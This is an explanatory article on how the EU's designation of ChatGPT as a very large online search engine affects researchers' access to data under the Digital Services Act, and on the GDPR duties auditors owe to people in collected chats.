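The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) can oblige a company to give researchers data, whereas United States law mostly determines whether a vendor can punish an auditor. The DSA's strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, which enforces those rules, designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (VLOSE), a category that had previously contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing.

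OpenAI has four months from notification, until January 2027, to comply with the new rules, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. As of early December 2026, researchers therefore cannot yet use those rules to get data from OpenAI.

The designation is based on OpenAI's own count. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing how companies calculate them. The 159.1 million figure is the average number of monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature, not of ChatGPT as a whole. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. That is more than four times the threshold, so a modest counting error would not bring it below the threshold.

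### Is a chatbot a search engine?

The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". The Commission's brief published reasoning, quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, is that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that meets the definition.

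*Searching for Answers* (2026), published six months earlier on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, makes a fuller case. It argues that "in any format" covers a written answer as well as a list of links, and that how the law treats a service should depend on what the service does rather than how it works.

ChatGPT is harder to classify as an "intermediary". An intermediary carries or stores other people's information, whereas ChatGPT writes its own text. *Searching for Answers* argues that ChatGPT stores users' feedback, which makes it a host, but storing feedback has little to do with finding websites. The legal scholar Joan Barata raised a related objection in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*. He thought that only some of ChatGPT's features were strictly search, and that a tool for finding sources differs from one that delivers elaborate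 answers, even if the latter searches first.

The Commission could have classified ChatGPT as a platform, the category for social media and marketplaces, instead of a search engine. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platforms get protection from liability for what their users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that someone other than OpenAI was responsible for its answers.

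A court may not settle the question soon. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations, but OpenAI did not contest the Commission's description of ChatGPT.

### Which conversations the designation covers

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the new duties cover. In Stan's election example, a request for the names of local candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

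This line would be hard to draw in practice, because ChatGPT, not the user, now controls when it searches. If Anna asks about lithium in pregnancy, ChatGPT may search medical websites one day and answer from its training the next. She might not notice the difference, but an auditor could often detect it from the search log in ChatGPT's page.

Earlier designations suggest a narrow scope. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network rather than its messages, and WhatsApp for its public Channels. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, observe that the decision on ChatGPT does not seem to separate the chatbot's functions. They add that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which may include the chat function. This argument is reasonable because a change to the model or its filters can affect answers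 with and without a search.

The DSA covers Microsoft's Copilot where it forms part of Bing, as Çetin and colleagues explain, and in 2024 the Commission demanded information about the election risks of Bing's AI features. Gemini is harder to classify because it has its own website, although Google Search uses the same technology for its AI Overviews. Claude is not a designated search engine, so researchers have no comparable right to data about it.

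### Two routes to a company's data

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data, both limited to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, health or minors. An audit of chatbots' answers in Polish about voting deadlines would easily qualify, but a test of how well ChatGPT does school mathematics probably would not.

| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
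|---|---|---|
| Data | Not public | Publicly accessible in the service's interface |
| Who qualifies | Researchers at research organisations, after vetting | Researchers who meet fewer conditions, including those at non-profits |
| Who receives the request | The regulator in the company's home country | The company |
| In effect | Fully since October 2025 | Since 2023 |
| What it might yield for ChatGPT | Refusal rates, or records of when ChatGPT searches the web | Published advertisements and, on a broad reading, answers |

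OpenAI's regulator is Ireland's media commission, Coimisiún na Meán, whose page *Vetted Researcher Data Access* describes both routes. Applicants for non-public data must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, they must also explain why they need the data and how they will protect it.

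This route could answer questions that no user-side method can. A vetted team could ask OpenAI how often ChatGPT refuses election questions in each EU language, or whether users in an A/B test got less cautious health advice. But OpenAI could ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't hold the data, or if disclosure would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. It would probably object on security or trade-secret grounds to a request for its system prompts.

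Researchers have little experience with the non-public route so far. AlgorithmWatch is using it to study whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. The German regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, of which researchers withdrew six, but these first few months brought too few applications to judge the system by.

Researchers outside Europe can also apply if they study risks within it. The Weizenbaum Institute in Germany notes that the law restricts the subject of the research but not the researcher's location.

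### Is a private answer publicly accessible?

Article 40(12) would help most user-side auditors more because it requires no application to a regulator and is open to non-profits. Its value for auditing chatbots depends on whether an answer written for one person is "publicly accessible", a phrase the DSA does not define.

On a narrow reading, ChatGPT's answer to Anna is not publicly accessible data, because it appears in her account, at an address that nobody else can normally open. Coimisiún na Meán gives a library of public posts as an example of such data, and a chatbot has few equivalents. Researchers could perhaps request conversations that users had published through shared links, but some people share a link expecting only a friend to read it. OpenAI could also argue that the article covers only data that already exist, and that an answer to a new question does not exist until its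 servers produce it.

On a broad reading, ChatGPT's answers count as publicly accessible because anyone can ask it a question, even without an account. An auditor who does so sees what it tells members of the public. The best argument for this reading is that Article 40(12) expressly applies to search engines, and Google also assembles its results on request, sometimes adjusting them to the person searching. If results produced on request never counted, the article would give researchers very little from search engines.

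Verfassungsblog (2025) supports interpreting the phrase broadly, though not specifically for chatbots. It argues that the definition need not be narrow because the law already protects other interests by limiting researchers to data that are necessary and proportionate for their work.

The broad reading is more convincing for an auditor's own questions than for other people's conversations. There is a good case that an answer about polling hours from a logged-out session is public. The case is weaker for answers that draw on an account's memory, since another person asking the same question might get something different. There is no good case for Anna's chat about Marta, which the public has never been able to see.

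On either reading, OpenAI must publish a repository of ChatGPT's advertisements, including the main criteria for targeting particular groups of users. Advertisers can supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where their products may be relevant. Olaizola Rosenblat argues that publishing the hints would show whether a company can ask to appear beside someone's account of their symptoms. She expects that OpenAI may resist publishing them, because a hint describes a conversation rather than a group of people.

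### The fine against X and the ban on scraping

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the DSA. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches: barriers to researchers' access to public data, a misleading blue checkmark and an inadequate advertising repository.

X restricted researchers through both its application process and its contract. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* reports that X rejected some applicants who were studying risks inside the EU only because they were based outside it. Successful applicants could collect one million posts a month by default, a tenth of what Twitter's earlier academic programme had allowed. X's terms also prohibited scraping, although the Commission considered scraping necessary for research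 into how the service works.

X has since promised to change its terms. According to Tech Policy Press' *What X’s Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, the new terms will state that they do not prohibit eligible researchers from scraping publicly available data. This removes one threat but does not oblige X to let researchers' software in, so its bot detection could still block a researcher who complies with the terms.

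The decision makes the meaning of "publicly accessible" important for ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms forbid automatic extraction, much as X's forbade scraping. If ChatGPT's answers to an auditor's questions are public data, OpenAI would have difficulty enforcing that ban against researchers who qualify under Article 40(12). If they are not, the ban stands, and researchers would have to apply for non-public data, ask users for their histories, copy answers by hand or risk breaking the contract.

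Even the broad reading would not protect companies that sell audits, because they are not independent of commercial interests. The same condition could exclude some newspapers. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that some platforms have continued to hint in meetings at legal action against researchers and non-profits.

### Checking the data that companies supply

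Researchers with official access still need to collect some data themselves. In 2026, Luka Bekavac and Simon Mayer audited the research interfaces of Meta and TikTok by comparing the data they provided with the posts in the feeds of test accounts. The interfaces omitted some posts and many details about them. Researchers using only the interfaces could not have known what was missing.

A company can also change which data it gives researchers. Meta has changed its definition of publicly available data three times since it launched its research interface, so a fall in the number of posts about a topic might result from a new definition rather than from people writing less about it.

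An interface for ChatGPT could have similar gaps. Suppose OpenAI gave vetted researchers a sample of German election questions, of which ChatGPT had declined to answer 5%, while donated chat histories from the same months showed it declining 20% of such questions. The difference might come from who donated, or from OpenAI counting only refusals by one filter. Researchers would need both sources, because without the histories they wouldn't think to question the 5% figure, and there are too few donors to establish the true rate.

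Independent collection is also faster. A journalist who finds a chatbot giving the wrong voting deadline a week before an election cannot wait for a regulator to approve a data request.

### What researchers owe the people in the chats

The GDPR gives users a right to their own data and also regulates what researchers do with it. It applies to teams in the EU and to teams elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. An American university that records the chats of volunteers in Germany through an extension would usually have to comply.

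Researchers need a legal basis for using the data. Consent is the obvious choice for volunteers, although a public university can often rely on its public task instead. Chats about health, religion, political opinions or sex life need a further justification under Article 9 of the GDPR, such as explicit consent. Volunteers can withdraw consent, so the team needs a way to find and remove one person's records.

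Anna's consent does not cover the information about Marta's illness and pregnancy. To use it, the team would need another legal basis, such as its public task, and the Article 9 exception for scientific research. That exception depends on EU or national law, so the same study may face different conditions in Ireland and Germany. The GDPR generally requires researchers to inform people whose data they obtained from someone else. They can be excused if this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect those people in other ways, for example by publishing information about the study.

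**Minimisation** means collecting only what the research question requires. Researchers studying chatbot answers about elections, for example, don't need Anna's conversation about Marta. Those who need full histories should be able to explain why, and could still leave out uploaded files or chats from before the study period. Researchers can keep data longer than the law allows for most other purposes, but only with suitable safeguards.

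The GDPR requires security measures that match the harm a leak could cause. For chats about health or politics, a team would normally encrypt the files, restrict who can open them and store names separately from the text. If the team replaces names with codes but can still link the codes to people, the GDPR still applies. The team must also assess the risks in writing before starting a large study of sensitive chats. After a leak, it generally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

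The GDPR also **limits how researchers share chats**. If they pay a company to label chats with its language model, they need a contract that restricts what the company does with the text, and extra safeguards may apply if the data leave the EU. Running a model on the university's own computers avoids most of these requirements. Publishing the chats themselves is rarely defensible, since removing names does not make them anonymous.

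Journalists have more freedom here, because the GDPR requires EU countries to provide exemptions for journalism where they are needed to protect free expression. Scripted test accounts also avoid most of these duties because the user is invented, but a chatbot's false answer about a real candidate is still personal data about that candidate.
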